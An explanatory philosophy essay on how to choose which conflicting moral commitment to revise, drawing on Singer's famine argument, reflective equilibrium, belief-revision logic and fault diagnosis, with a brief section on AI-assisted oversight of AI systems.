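# Which commitment to give up when a consistency check exposes conflicting values

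## What a consistency check on values shows and what it leaves open

A moral commitment is any moral claim a person accepts, whether about a single act or acts in general. People acquire commitments from family, law, religion and argument, and they rarely compare them. A consistency check tests whether several commitments can all be true together. Philosophers have run such checks by argument since antiquity, and software can now run them on lists of ordinary sentences. A failed check gives a person reason to change something but doesn't show what to change, because dropping a correct commitment removes the conflict just as completely as dropping a mistaken one.

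### The drowning child and famine relief

A famous example is an essay the philosopher Peter Singer wrote in November 1971, while refugees in East Bengal were dying for lack of food, shelter and medical care. Giving What We Can, an organisation that asks people to pledge a tenth of their income to good causes, reproduces it in full as *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*. Singer held that anyone who can prevent something very bad without sacrificing anything morally significant ought to do it. Someone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought therefore to wade in, since muddy clothes are trivial beside a death. He added that distance makes no difference, so a stranger ten thousand miles away has the same claim as a neighbour's child ten yards away. He concluded that it is wrong to buy clothes one does not need when the money could go to famine relief, although most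 people regard such giving as generous and optional.

Peter Unger, another philosopher, later argued that people's reactions to such cases depend on how conspicuous the suffering is. Huemer (2008), in *Revisionary Intuitionism*, set out the resulting puzzle as three claims that most people find right on first hearing:

- (a) Refusing to save the child in the pond is seriously wrong.
- (b) Refusing to donate to famine relief is not seriously wrong.
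- (c) How conspicuous someone's suffering is makes no moral difference to the duty to help.

These sentences do not contradict each other as they stand, because a person could accept all of them and hold that the pond and the famine differ in some further way that matters. The clash needs the extra assumption that the two refusals differ only in how conspicuous the suffering is. By (c), conspicuousness makes no moral difference. Two acts that differ only in a respect that makes no moral difference are equally wrong or equally innocent, so (a) and (b) cannot both be true.

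Unger's evidence only concerns why people react differently to the two cases. It doesn't by itself show that there is no other important difference between them, but we can assume so for now, which leaves a choice among (a), (b) and (c).

Singer and Unger give up (b). Doing so is more demanding than it first looks, because their argument requires more than a modest donation. Someone who has already given away most of their income must still wade in if they pass the pond, and if the distant child has an equal claim, they must also keep giving. Singer also denies that killing differs morally from letting die. Huemer points out that, on these views combined, failing to donate almost all of one's wealth is morally comparable to murder.

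Giving up (a) means accepting that letting the child drown is not seriously wrong, which hardly anyone is willing to do. Giving up (c) preserves ordinary practice but requires explaining why a child in plain view should have a much stronger claim to help than a child in equal danger out of sight. Huemer's imagined sceptic finds none of these options clearly better and withholds judgment.

### Principles, case judgments and intuitions

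A principle is a general moral claim that settles many cases. Claim (c) and Singer's rule about preventing very bad things are both principles. A case judgment is a verdict on one act or situation, such as (a). Claim (b) covers a whole class of refusals, so it fits less neatly, but it works as a case judgment when one person applies it to one appeal for money. Philosophers often use "judgment" more broadly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, an entry on the method of adjusting principles and judgments until they agree, follows John Rawls in including judgments at every level of generality.

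An intuition is a claim's seeming true before anyone considers an argument for it. Huemer separates this seeming from belief, using an example from mathematics. It seems obvious that for any well-formed description there is a set of exactly the things that fit it. The description "is not a member of itself" leads to a contradiction, yet the idea still seems right to people who know it is false. Moral intuitions can outlast belief in the same way. Someone whom Singer has convinced may still feel that they did little wrong by ignoring an appeal, and this feeling doesn't show that they have changed their mind back. Calling one of the three claims intuitive also doesn't help in choosing among them, because most people find all three intuitive.

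A conflict set is a group of commitments that cannot all be true, where removing any one of them ends the conflict. If we hold the assumption about conspicuousness fixed, (a), (b) and (c) form a conflict set. The direction of revision is the choice of which one to give up.

### What follows from a contradiction

A contradiction proves that at least one claim in the conflict set is false. It does not prove which, and two or all three of the claims might be false. A person who rejects (a) and keeps (b) and (c) has a consistent outlook, according to which walking past the pond is not seriously wrong.

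In *The Nature of Apories*, Rescher (2009) discussed philosophical puzzles he called "apories", groups of theses that are plausible one by one but incompatible together. He observed that logic alone requires a person to abandon something but does not indicate what. One of his examples, from Greek ethics, combines the claims that virtuous action is pointless unless it produces happiness, that virtuous action has a point, and that virtuous action does not always produce happiness. The Stoics rejected the first claim. Plato's character Thrasymachus rejected the second, denying that virtue has any real foundation. Plato himself rejected the third, insisting that virtue always brings happiness, at least to the right-minded. All three responses restored consistency, but they led to very different moralities.

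The same structure explains why a valid argument so often fails to settle a moral dispute. Given the assumption, any two of (a), (b) and (c) imply that the third is false. Singer wrote that his conclusion must stand, however strange it appears, unless someone rejects his principle or finds a fault in the reasoning. An opponent can accept all of this and reject the principle because the conclusion is strange.

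Computer scientists study the same situation in lists of logical constraints. *An ASP-Based Framework for MUSes* (2025) defines a "minimal unsatisfiable subset" exactly as a conflict set is defined above, with constraints in place of commitments. Removing any one member of a conflict set makes the rest consistent, so removing more than one is unnecessary. A conflict set with *n* members therefore has exactly *n* minimal repairs, and none is better than another on purely logical grounds.

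The number of conflicts a commitment takes part in does not measure how likely it is to be false, so changing as few commitments as possible is not a reliable way to choose which to give up. Where conflict sets overlap, this rule does favor one repair over others. A repair must remove at least one member of every conflict set, so minimal repairs are the minimal "hitting sets" of the conflicts (*Efficiently Explaining CSPs with Unsatisfiable Subset Optimization*, 2021). Suppose a person accepts (a), (b) and (c) and also believes (d), that the only duty anyone has to strangers is not to harm them. Letting the child drown does not harm the child in the sense used in (d), so (a) and (d) form a second conflict set. The person can end both conflicts by dropping (a) alone, or by dropping (d) together with either (b) or (c). Under the rule of fewest changes, the person would give up (a), the judgment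 that one must save the child, which is probably the commitment most people would least like to lose.

### Detecting a conflict and locating the error

Finding a conflict set can be hard. Any two of (a), (b) and (c) are compatible, even with the assumption in place, so comparing commitments in pairs will never reveal the conflict. He, Kirschbaum and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Global Consistency Repair for Natural-Language Claim Sets*, prove that this can happen with larger collections too. They also describe conflicts that involve every claim in a list. For example, in a ring of people, each claim might say that one person agrees or disagrees with the next on some yes-or-no question. If the number of claimed disagreements is odd, the claims cannot all be true, but dropping any one of them makes the rest consistent.

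He and colleagues built a program for such cases. It asks a language model whether a group of claims is consistent, splits an inconsistent group, and tests the parts against the rest until it has isolated a smallest clashing group. Then it deletes enough claims to break every conflict it has found. One test used lists of 24 to 32 factual claims, each with two to six planted contradictions. When asked directly for the largest consistent selection, Claude Opus 4.6 kept about 57% of the valid claims. It recognised that there was a conflict but discarded far too much. With the stepwise search it kept about 97%. On a second set of lists the same model did slightly better with the direct request (98% against 96%), but the first result is enough to show that detecting an inconsistency and isolating its source are separate abilities.

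Neither ability is enough to find the false claim. He and colleagues compared each repair with whichever valid smallest repair it matched best, so a program could score as well by deleting the accurate half of a contradictory pair as by deleting the inaccurate half. This is a reasonable way to grade a program whose job is to restore consistency. They warn that "consistency should not be equated with truth", and that automatic deletion may suppress valid or minority evidence. They also suggest a version in which deleting some claims, such as those from better sources, carries a larger penalty. But the consistency check can't supply those penalties. With factual claims one can often look up the source. For (a), (b) and (c), one would have to decide how much each claim deserves to be believed, which is what the person was trying to find out.

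### Two ways of ending a conflict wrongly

Suppose Singer is right and the mistaken commitment is (b). Someone notices the conflict, thinks it over honestly and gives up (c), which is correct. Because (c) is a principle, the mistake affects more than their view of famine relief. They will also discount out-of-sight suffering in cases they have not yet met.

Another person keeps all three and looks for new reasons to support (b), perhaps that aid rarely reaches those who need it, or that millions of others could give instead. Either reason restores consistency by denying that conspicuousness is the only difference between the cases. Singer replied to the first that expert observers can direct aid to a refugee in Bengal almost as effectively as to someone on one's own block. He replied to the second that a passer-by at the pond is no less obliged to help because other people are standing around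 doing nothing, and he called the appeal to numbers "an ideal excuse for inactivity". The person is rationalising if they adopted the new reason because it protected a conclusion they already favoured.

But the same reason can also belong to an honest correction. Singer conceded that distance may once have justified helping the poor of one's own town before famine victims in India, when people were in a poor position to judge and deliver help so far away. A donor who said then that the money would do more good at home could have been right. And if Singer is wrong about (b), his own revision discards a correct commitment. In each case the person ends up with consistent views, which would pass a second consistency check.

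### An overseer with AI help

People who supervise AI systems face this problem whenever they judge whether a system's conduct is acceptable. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a plan from the AI company Google DeepMind, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) treat AI systems more capable than their overseers as a serious possibility, and they expect supervision to get harder as the gap widens. They therefore propose using AI to help supervise. This is called amplified oversight, or scalable oversight, as Bridgers, Jain and colleagues note. The aim, according to Google DeepMind (2025), is to be able to tell whether an AI's answers are good or bad. An amplified overseer is a person who uses AI help to judge more of an AI system's work than they could alone.

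An AI assistant may help by reading a long piece of work and pointing out likely faults. Two AI systems may debate, each attacking the other's answer in front of a human judge. In iterated amplification, an overseer splits a hard question into parts and passes them to AI systems trained to answer as the overseer would with similar help, in effect consulting many assisted copies of themselves.

An overseer can eventually test some work, by running the program or checking the proof, but there is no answer key for values. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) studies methods, including debate, that make a language model more accurate without outside labels by making its answers fit together. According to its analysis, these methods should work when the model's starting point is already a good approximation to the process that generates the correct answers.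 The parallel condition for an overseer would be that their moral commitments are mostly sound to begin with, and nobody can verify that by checking them against a list of correct ones.

AI help makes conflicts much easier to find. A hundred commitments contain 4,950 pairs, too many for most people to compare by hand, and comparing pairs would still miss a three-way clash like the one among (a), (b) and (c). A program can test whole groups. But suppose it reports ten conflict sets of three commitments each, with no overlap between sets. The overseer can resolve each conflict by giving up any one of its three commitments, which allows 59,049 minimal repairs. If those ten are the only conflicts, every one of these repairs is consistent, so the overseer needs some other ground for choosing among them.

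## Why reflective equilibrium does not say which judgment to give up

Most moral philosophers handle conflicts like the one among (a), (b) and (c) by reflective equilibrium, revising principles and judgments about cases until the two agree. T. M. Scanlon, one of its leading defenders, calls it the only defensible method. If any established method could supply a reason to give up one of the three rather than another, this one should.

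### The method in steps

Reflective equilibrium began in logic in the 1950s, when the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that rules of inference and the particular inferences people accept justify each other. His instruction, quoted in Kauppinen and Hirvelä's handbook chapter *Reflective Equilibrium* (2022), is to amend a rule if it yields an inference "we are unwilling to accept", and to reject an inference if it violates a rule "we are unwilling to amend". For example, someone may reason that rain makes the street wet, the street is wet, and so it has rained. When they remember that a neighbour hoses the pavement, they will want a better rule. But a gambler who bets on tails because a fair coin has just landed heads five times should give up the inference, since it violates the rule that one toss doesn't affect the next. Goodman's instruction helps a person who is willing to give up only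 the rule or only the inference, but not someone who is attached to both or equally ready to give up either.

John Rawls applied the idea to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and gave the method its name. Cath (2016), in another handbook chapter called *Reflective Equilibrium*, follows Scanlon in dividing it into three stages:

1. Collect one's initial judgments about the subject. Rawls kept only "considered" judgments, those a person makes when well informed, calm, confident and with nothing to gain from the answer.
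2. Look for principles that account for these judgments, so that someone who simply applied the principles would arrive at the same verdicts.
3. Where judgments and principles conflict, revise, add or remove items on either side until everything agrees.

In the pond example, all three judgments enter at the first stage, including (c), since a considered judgment can be general. Singer's rule about preventing very bad things is a candidate for the second stage. It accounts for (a) but, given some modest facts about what money can do, conflicts with (b). That conflict leads to the third stage.

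Rawls's filter does not settle the matter, because read strictly it would leave almost nobody qualified to judge what the rich owe the poor. Anyone with money to spare gains from (b), so their belief in (b) would not count as a considered judgment. The people who would receive the aid have an interest in the opposite answer, so the filter would exclude their judgments too.

Rawls also distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. In narrow reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit their initial judgments and smooths out a few irregularities. In wide reflective equilibrium, which Rawls and Norman Daniels preferred, the person also considers rival principles, the arguments for each, and background theories from philosophy and the sciences. Rawls, for example, assumed that persons are fundamentally separate, so a benefit to one doesn't make up for a harm to another.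 Derek Parfit thought the boundaries between persons were much less important, which makes it easier to accept principles that trade one person's loss against another's gain. Daniels added that background theories need some support independent of the judgments they are supposed to help justify.

In the pond case, wide reflective equilibrium also considers Unger's psychology of conspicuousness and the economics of aid. Both may bear on which commitment is mistaken. But a person could also be wrong about either of them, so including them adds possible revisions as well as reasons.

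### Where the instructions stop

When principles and convictions conflict, Rawls allows either to change, but he gives more weight to the convictions people are surest of. People are sure that racial discrimination and religious intolerance are unjust, so any acceptable principle should fit those convictions. They are less sure how a society should distribute wealth, so there they should be readier to follow a principle. Even the firm convictions are only "provisional fixed points", which a person may revise later. This guidance helps someone who is firm about one commitment and hesitant about the other. But many people are firm that they must save a child drowning in a pond and also quite firm that they do no serious wrong by keeping their money.

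Fanselow (2011), in *Moral Intuitions and Their Role in Justification*, objects that reflective equilibrium gives no more guidance on choosing between a principle and an intuition than the demand for consistency alone does. He credits the complaint to Kwame Anthony Appiah, who suggested that reflective equilibrium might be a name for the problem rather than its solution. Cath, who is explaining the method rather than attacking it, also concedes that its proponents say less about how to make this choice than one might like.

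Kauppinen and Hirvelä illustrate the gap with an imaginary case. Oona wants to know what makes a distribution of wealth just. She believes, among other things, that hard work deserves a reward, that taxes should provide a good life for everyone, and that nobody should interfere with people's economic choices unless they choose to harm others. She also believes that determinism is true and rules out moral responsibility. She used to think the American economy was unjust, but she sets this judgment aside because she may only be envious of the very rich.

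She considers the principle of maximising total well-being, but it clashes with her beliefs about reward and non-interference, which are already in tension with her view of responsibility. She could reach a coherent outlook by giving up those two beliefs. Instead, she adopts a principle close to Rawls's, which calls for fair access to advantages and for rules that most benefit the worst off. She then rewords the principle and four of her moral beliefs to make them fit, and she is prepared to modify her view of free will because she is surer of her ethics than of her metaphysics. Someone surer of determinism than of desert could have followed the same steps and accepted the utilitarian principle.

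Kauppinen and Hirvelä count eight points at which a user of reflective equilibrium has to choose between two versions of the method, giving 2⁸ = 256 variants. One of the eight choices is how to adjust judgments and principles to each other. A user can work from their confidence in each separate claim, or compare whole packages of claims and take the most plausible. So anyone who wants the method to determine which commitment to give up has to add a rule to it.

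### Keeping what one holds most confidently

Oona's rule was to keep what she was surest of. The philosopher Richard Brandt, a critic of reflective equilibrium, stated this rule most precisely. As Fanselow reports it, a person gives each belief a number for how strongly they hold it, then resolves conflicts in the way that keeps their overall level of conviction highest.

Suppose a person's confidence, out of 100, is 95 in (a), 60 in (b) and 80 in (c). Dropping (b) loses the least confidence, so this person ends up agreeing with Singer. Someone with 80 in (b) and 60 in (c) drops (c) instead. "Overall level" could mean total or average confidence, and the two can give different results. Suppose the first person also has a confidence of 50 in (d), the belief that our only duty to strangers is not to harm them, which conflicts with (a). They can drop (a) alone and keep a total of 190, or drop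 (b) and (d) and keep 175. Maximizing the total therefore means giving up (a), the belief they are surest of. Maximizing the average would keep (a), but the average is highest if they also drop (c) and believe only (a).

The rule also rewards stubbornness. Fanselow imagines a dogmatist who would give up any other belief to keep one favourite, whatever the evidence. If the favourite is (b), the dogmatist gives up (a) or (c) and ends up with consistent beliefs. Brandt also saw this kind of problem and took it as a reason to reject the method.

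Leaving out hesitant judgments at the start, as Rawls advised, can make things worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who still feels a faint pull towards equality and liberty. If this person must discard every judgment they hold without confidence, they lose the ones most likely to correct the others. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, gives a more abstract case in which a person weakly accepts all ten verdicts that follow from one principle and is certain of just one of the ten that follow from its rival. Discarding the weak judgments favours the rival principle because of that single verdict. Knight would include the weak judgments, which seems right, but he leaves it to the individual to decide how much ten weak judgments weigh against one strong one.

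### Favouring the starting point, or leaving it behind

Catherine Elgin proposed a presumption in favour of commitments that are reasonable to hold at the outset. She worried that a set of beliefs can be coherent because the person holding it has ignored everything that doesn't fit. Giving some weight to what people thought before they began theorising ties the result to something outside the theory.

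In the pond example (a) and (b) clearly qualify, since people believe them before they encounter any philosophy. It's less clear whether (c) does, because most people agree with it when they first hear it but few would have thought of it themselves. If (c) has no presumption in its favour, it should probably be given up. If it has one, all three start with the same standing and Elgin's proposal doesn't help. The presumption is weak in any case, because she allows that considerations with no initial standing can sometimes displace those that have it. Her proposal is more useful against beliefs that people adopt only after the conflict comes up. Someone who decides at that point that aid never reaches anyone needs evidence, because the belief has no presumption in its favour.

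Michael DePaul denied that starting commitments should determine the outcome. If initial levels of commitment fixed every revision, he observed, a machine could do the rest of the work, and we would have to assume that we start with as much moral truth as we will ever have. His "radical" version lets reflection overturn anything, so that someone could even convert to the outlook of Marx or Nietzsche. Experience can justify a revision as well as argument can. Knight, who defends this version, thinks a white middle-class man may rightly revise his views after seeing a film about the daily lives of black working-class women, because the film makes up for something missing in his upbringing.

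A donor who spends a month in a refugee camp and can no longer believe (b) has therefore not violated the method, and neither has a reader who gives up (a) after long reflection and reading a lot of Nietzsche. The camp changed the donor's mind by making suffering conspicuous, which according to (c) makes no difference to what anyone owes. It may still have helped the donor notice a duty they already had. DePaul's version makes it easier to escape a bad starting point than the confidence rule does, but it permits revision in every direction.

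### Keeping what holds the other beliefs together

Fanselow wanted a rule to settle the choice instead of leaving it to the person. His rule is to keep the belief that contributes most to the coherence of everything else the person believes. Coherence here consists of consistency, connectedness and comprehensiveness. Connectedness is the number and strength of the links by which beliefs support one another. For example, "all ravens are black", "this bird is a raven" and "this bird is black" are better connected than three unrelated facts. Comprehensiveness is the range of further questions on which the beliefs yield a verdict.

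Fanselow illustrates the rule with a man who weighed 200 pounds last week, thinks he has kept to his diet, and steps on a reliable scale that reads 205. The man could restore consistency by denying that 205 is more than 200, but so much depends on arithmetic that he does better to doubt that he kept to his diet. Fanselow applies the rule only when a conflict turns up, because a person who went looking for the most coherent set of beliefs possible might end up with a bizarre one.

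Fanselow tests it on the drowning child. The verdict on the pond is one of countless similar verdicts, since people nearly always judge that someone who could easily save a person in front of them must do so. A duty of easy rescue underlies these verdicts. Rejecting it would be hard to square with any duty to help others, and Fanselow knows of no position that keeps such a duty while rejecting the verdict on the pond. Jan Narveson rejects both, holding that we must help only those we have agreed to help or whose plight we caused. The belief that we may give little or nothing to distant strangers has less support. Most people think morality leaves them room for their own projects, but this supports only a limit on how much they must give, and most well-off people would still owe a good deal more than they give. Fanselow concludes that (b) should be given up, though he claims only a strong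 prima facie case for this, since he has not traced all the connections.

Fanselow's comparison covers (a) and (b). He argues separately against two attempts to find a morally important difference between the cases, but he doesn't use his rule to measure what a person would lose by giving up (c). The loss may be small, since someone who dropped (c) could keep both the duty of easy rescue and their usual spending. But (c) is close to the belief that a person's claim on us doesn't depend on whether we happen to be looking, which has many connections of its own. The rule needs a way to compare these losses, and Fanselow admits he doesn't have a full one. He compares a set of beliefs that scores 1 for consistency, 0.9 for comprehensiveness and 0.01 for connectedness with another that scores 1, 0.45 and 0.45. The first has the higher sum (1.91 against 1.90), yet he is inclined to call the second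 more coherent. He also grants that nobody can hold all their moral beliefs in mind at once, so in practice a person gives up whichever belief seems less central after careful thought.

Fanselow's rule deals with the dogmatist, because certainty about (b) no longer protects it. The rule also gives some protection when a person wrongly drops (a) to save (b), which may leave no conflict and so make (b) appear justified. Fanselow therefore counts earlier beliefs among the inputs unless the procedure itself has ruled them out, so a person who follows the rule has to remember what they gave up.

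However, which commitments are central depends on what else a person believes. For a follower of Narveson, (b) is well connected to other beliefs and (a) is not, so the same rule can lead two people to give up different judgments. Fanselow accepts this, since a belief can be justified for one person and not for another, and a justified belief can be false. But it means that a mistaken commitment is hardest to remove when most of a person's other beliefs depend on it.

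### Whether the starting judgments deserve any trust

All these rules work on judgments the person already has. Brandt objected that nobody has given a reason to think that strongly held beliefs are more credible, and that a coherent set of beliefs might be a coherent fiction. Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath pressed this objection with the example of a person whose considered judgment is that they should kill people at random. If the method bars no judgment for its content, this person could follow it faithfully and keep the belief.

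Scanlon replied that the justification comes from the process of identifying one's judgments, learning more about them and modifying them in the light of principles. Kauppinen and Hirvelä report Cath's point that one or two terrible judgments would not survive this. The killer would need a whole system of bad beliefs, and it's then less obvious that they are unreasonable as well as badly wrong. That is a fair answer about isolated errors, but it's less reassuring about errors that a whole society shares.

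Kauppinen and Hirvelä conclude that the starting judgments need some credibility that doesn't come from their fit with one another, and that coherence can then strengthen it. Fanselow disagrees, and thinks the judgments that survive are credible because of their relation to the rest. If Kauppinen and Hirvelä are right, a person deciding among (a), (b) and (c) would want to know how credible each was before the comparison began, and reflective equilibrium doesn't provide that information. If Fanselow is right, the judgments have no such prior credibility, and the decision depends entirely on his measure of coherence, which is incomplete.

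### Several stopping points for one person

One person can also reach more than one equilibrium. Someone could give up (b), start donating, and bring the rest of their beliefs into line, or they could give up (c) and work out a theory of why visible need matters more. Rawls acknowledged that where people end up may depend on the judgments they start with and the course their reflection happens to take. The order in which they meet the cases may matter too. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2015 that order and framing influenced professional philosophers, and that neither expertise nor reflection reduced the effect.

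Knight replies that the complaint assumes we can choose between theories without relying on judgments, and that we can't. Scanlon advises two people who reach different equilibria to trace where they diverged and ask who made the better decision there. If neither did, both views may be equally justified. One person can do the same by going back to the point where they gave up (b) and asking whether they would do so again, which is a good way to catch a careless step. But if both routes still look acceptable, the person has two justified answers and must still decide whether to send the money.

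### The charge that the method is empty

Some critics think wide reflective equilibrium is not a method, because it can include any argument, even arguments against relying on intuitions. Singer called it "close to vacuous". Joseph Raz said it only returns us to the usual philosophical argument about the merits of various theories.

Scanlon thinks the charge is largely correct but does little damage to reflective equilibrium. He says Rawls prescribes "a level playing field" on which judgments and principles of every degree of generality compete. This rules out declaring some class of judgments justified in advance on another basis, or leaving out any class of considered judgments. Singer had once proposed to do both, by setting aside all our particular moral judgments and starting again from axioms as close to self-evident as we can get. By Scanlon's standard, nobody may reject (a) merely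 because it concerns one case, or protect (c) merely because it is a principle.

So the method requires someone who holds all three claims to change something, and Scanlon's level playing field allows any of their relevant beliefs to count in deciding what. But to decide, they also need a view of how much a strong reaction to one case should count against a general claim like (c), and they have to support that view with ethical argument.

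## Finding every commitment that could give way

Under Scanlon's level playing field, any relevant belief can count in settling a conflict, so a person has to know which beliefs are relevant. These include more than the three claims about the pond and the famine. The claims conflict because of other, unstated beliefs that the argument relies on, and any of those could be the mistaken one.

### The unstated premises

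So far a single assumption, that the two refusals differ only in how conspicuous the suffering is, has held the conflict together. It covers several separate claims. Written out, the conflict set contains (a), (b), (c) and these four:

- A donation would save a child about as surely as wading into the pond would.
- Donating would cost the giver about as much as the rescue would cost the passer-by.
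- Once success and cost are equal, conspicuousness is the only difference between the two refusals that could matter morally.
- Two acts that differ in no way that matters morally are equally wrong.

If (c) and these four premises are true, refusing to donate is exactly as wrong as leaving the child to drown, so (a) and (b) cannot both be right. Dropping any one of these seven commitments ends the conflict, so there are seven minimal repairs rather than the three there seemed to be.

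The premise about success is factual. If a donation equal to the price of a ruined suit had only one chance in a hundred of saving a child, refusing to donate would be quite different from refusing to rescue the child, and a person could keep (a), (b) and (c). A defender of Singer could ask for a hundred such donations, which would save one child on average, but they would cost a hundred times as much as the rescue, so the premise about cost would fail. Evidence about what aid achieves therefore bears on both premises.

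The premise about cost is also ambiguous. In the version Huemer discusses, the passer-by muddies their clothes and misses a lecture they were on their way to give, and one donation could easily match that. The costs are therefore comparable if we compare the next gift with the next rescue. But Unger's argument applies again after every donation, so over a lifetime giving costs far more than rescuing children from ponds, because few people pass more than one drowning child.

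The premise that nothing else matters is the hardest to be sure of, because we can't know that a list of irrelevant differences is complete. The obvious candidates are distance, the number of other people who could help, and whether the danger is sudden or permanent. People also react to some features without knowing it. Unger concluded from a long series of invented cases that people find it harder to justify moving a person into an object than moving the object into the person. He thought this rule was silly, and hardly anyone listing their moral beliefs from memory would include it.

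Few people would give up the premise that acts are equally wrong when they differ in no way that matters. Huemer accepts a similar principle, that two things identical in every non-evaluative respect are morally indistinguishable. The first premise still belongs on the list, because (a), (b) and (c) are compatible without it.

Arguments against principles leave out premises too. Fanselow discusses a familiar objection to act-utilitarianism, the view that one ought to do whatever maximises overall happiness. A doctor could save five dying patients by killing one healthy patient and giving them his organs. Almost everyone judges that this would be wrong, act-utilitarianism seems to require it, and the objector concludes that act-utilitarianism is false. Fanselow points out that this doesn't follow from the intuition alone. It would follow if we had to reject every theory that conflicts with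 an intuition, but intuitions conflict with one another, so nobody can apply that rule consistently. If only some conflicts refute a theory, the objector needs a reason to think this is one of them. The objection also assumes that everything else is equal. A utilitarian who doubts that killing patients would maximise happiness in any real hospital can keep both the principle and the judgment that the killing would be wrong.

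### The Duhem-Quine point

Pierre Duhem, a French physicist, described the same situation in experimental science in 1906. To get a prediction out of a hypothesis, a physicist also needs assumptions about the instruments and the surrounding conditions. When the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is wrong, and the experiment does not show which. The philosopher W. V. Quine extended this in 1951 to everything a person believes, arguing that one can keep any statement, whatever happens, by changing enough of the others. Philosophers call the combined view the Duhem-Quine thesis.

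Two cases from astronomy show how much can depend on which belief is given up. In the 1840s Uranus was not moving as Newton's theory predicted. Astronomers kept the theory, gave up the assumption that they knew all the planets, and in 1846 found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. Mercury's orbit also departed from the predictions, and again some astronomers proposed an unseen planet. Nobody found one. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the discrepancy, so this time the error was in Newton's theory. In both cases the failed prediction did not settle which belief to drop, and astronomers needed further observations to find out.

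Someone who hears Singer's argument can check two of the seven items by observation, finding out what aid achieves and what they can afford. It makes sense to do this early, because the facts about aid don't depend on which moral commitment is right. If both factual premises hold up, five candidates remain, and further observation won't help choose among them.

### Belief revision and entrenchment

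Logicians and computer scientists have worked out what must be added to logic for a revision to have a definite result. The dominant theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), is the AGM model, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier studied changes in legal codes, where repealing one rule may require repealing others that imply it.

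In the model, giving up a belief is called contraction. To stop believing a sentence, a person looks for the largest subsets of their beliefs that do not imply it, and there are usually several. A selection function chooses the best of these subsets, and the person keeps the beliefs that all the chosen subsets share.

We can apply this to (a), (b) and (c) by contracting the contradiction, with the four unstated premises fixed. The largest consistent parts are {(a), (b)}, {(a), (c)} and {(b), (c)}, and the person keeps only the commitments that appear in every pair they choose. Choosing only {(a), (c)} means dropping (b), as Singer does. Choosing both {(a), (b)} and {(a), (c)} means keeping (a) and no longer believing (b) or (c). Choosing all three pairs leaves the person with none of the commitments. The basic rules of the model allow all of these results.

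The person has to start from a written list of commitments, not from everything those commitments imply. In classical logic, a contradiction implies every sentence. If people believed everything that followed from their beliefs, any two people with inconsistent beliefs would believe exactly the same things, and there would be nothing to choose between.

The list should also record which commitments depend on others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Abe and Bob, who both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe holds the two beliefs separately, while Bob believes that Smith will vote for the subsidy if and only if her party supports it. When they learn that the party won't support it, Abe still expects her to vote for it and Bob doesn't. People who accept (b) can differ in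 the same way. Learning that aid works removes the reason for (b) if someone believed it only because they thought aid was wasted, but someone who simply finds (b) right still has a conflict to resolve.

To choose systematically which belief to give up, a person needs a ranking of their beliefs, which Gärdenfors called epistemic entrenchment. One belief is more entrenched than another if it is more useful in inquiry or deliberation, and the person gives up the less entrenched one. The ranking is meant to come from explanatory power and informational value. A law of nature explains much more than a single fact, so in general the law should stay.

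A few formal rules constrain the ranking. If one belief entails another, it cannot be the more entrenched, because anyone who gives up the entailed belief must also give up the belief that entails it. Given the facts of the pond, Singer's rule about preventing very bad things entails (a), the verdict on the pond, so his rule cannot rank above (a). It can still rank above (b), which contradicts it. None of (a), (b) and (c) entails another by itself, so the formal rules allow any order among them.

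Gärdenfors's own suggestion would probably mean keeping (c), since it applies to far more cases than (a) or (b). But the usefulness of principles doesn't show that they are more reliable than case judgments. A principle that ranks people by caste is false, even though it settles thousands of questions about who may marry, eat or work with whom, and someone who organises their life around it would find it very hard to give up.

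### Locating an error from overlapping conflicts

Engineers looking for a broken part have the same difficulty, but a broken part often causes more than one symptom, and comparing the symptoms can identify it. Reiter (1987) set out the logic of this in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*. He defined a conflict set as a group of components that cannot all be working, given the device's design and observed behavior. A diagnosis is a minimal set of components whose failure would explain every observation. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. We can find the minimal repairs of a set of commitments in the same way.

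One of Reiter's examples is a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. Given 1, 0 and 1, it should output 10 (binary for two), but a faulty one outputs 01. The right-hand digit is wrong, so gates X₁ and X₂ cannot both be working. The left-hand digit is also wrong, so X₁, A₂ and O₁ cannot all be working. X₁ is in both conflicts, so its failure alone would explain both errors. Otherwise X₂ must have failed together with either A₂ or O₁. Reiter notes that people normally expect components to fail independently, so they judge a single fault more likely than a double one.

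The same reasoning works for commitments. Suppose a person who accepts (a), (b) and (c) also believes the following:

- (e) The well-off people of a country, taken together, do something seriously wrong if they let a famine continue when they could cheaply end it.
- (f) If it is seriously wrong for a group to refuse help, it is seriously wrong for each member to refuse to do their part.

If donating counts as doing one's part, then (b), (e) and (f) form a second conflict set, and (b) belongs to both.

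Suppose each of the five commitments has a 0.1 chance of being wrong, and the errors are independent, so a mistake in one doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. In *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, De Kleer and Williams (1987) assumed that faults in electronic components are independent, which let them find the probability of any combination of faults by multiplying the probabilities for the separate components.

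The chance that (a), (b) and (c) are all right is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.729. The first conflict rules that out, leaving cases with a total probability of 0.271. Since (b) had a 0.1 chance of being wrong before the conflict, the chance that it is wrong is now 0.1 / 0.271, or about 0.37.

If both conflicts hold, either (b) is wrong, which has a probability of 0.1, or (b) is right and a different commitment is wrong in each conflict. The chance that at least one of (a) and (c) is wrong is 0.19, and the same goes for (e) and (f), so the second possibility has a probability of 0.9 × 0.19 × 0.19, or about 0.032. The two possibilities add up to about 0.132, and 0.1 of that comes from (b) being wrong. The probability that (b) is wrong, given both conflicts, is therefore about 0.75.

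| Commitment | Chance of being wrong at the start | After the first conflict | After both conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| (b) | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| (a) and (c), each | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.20 |
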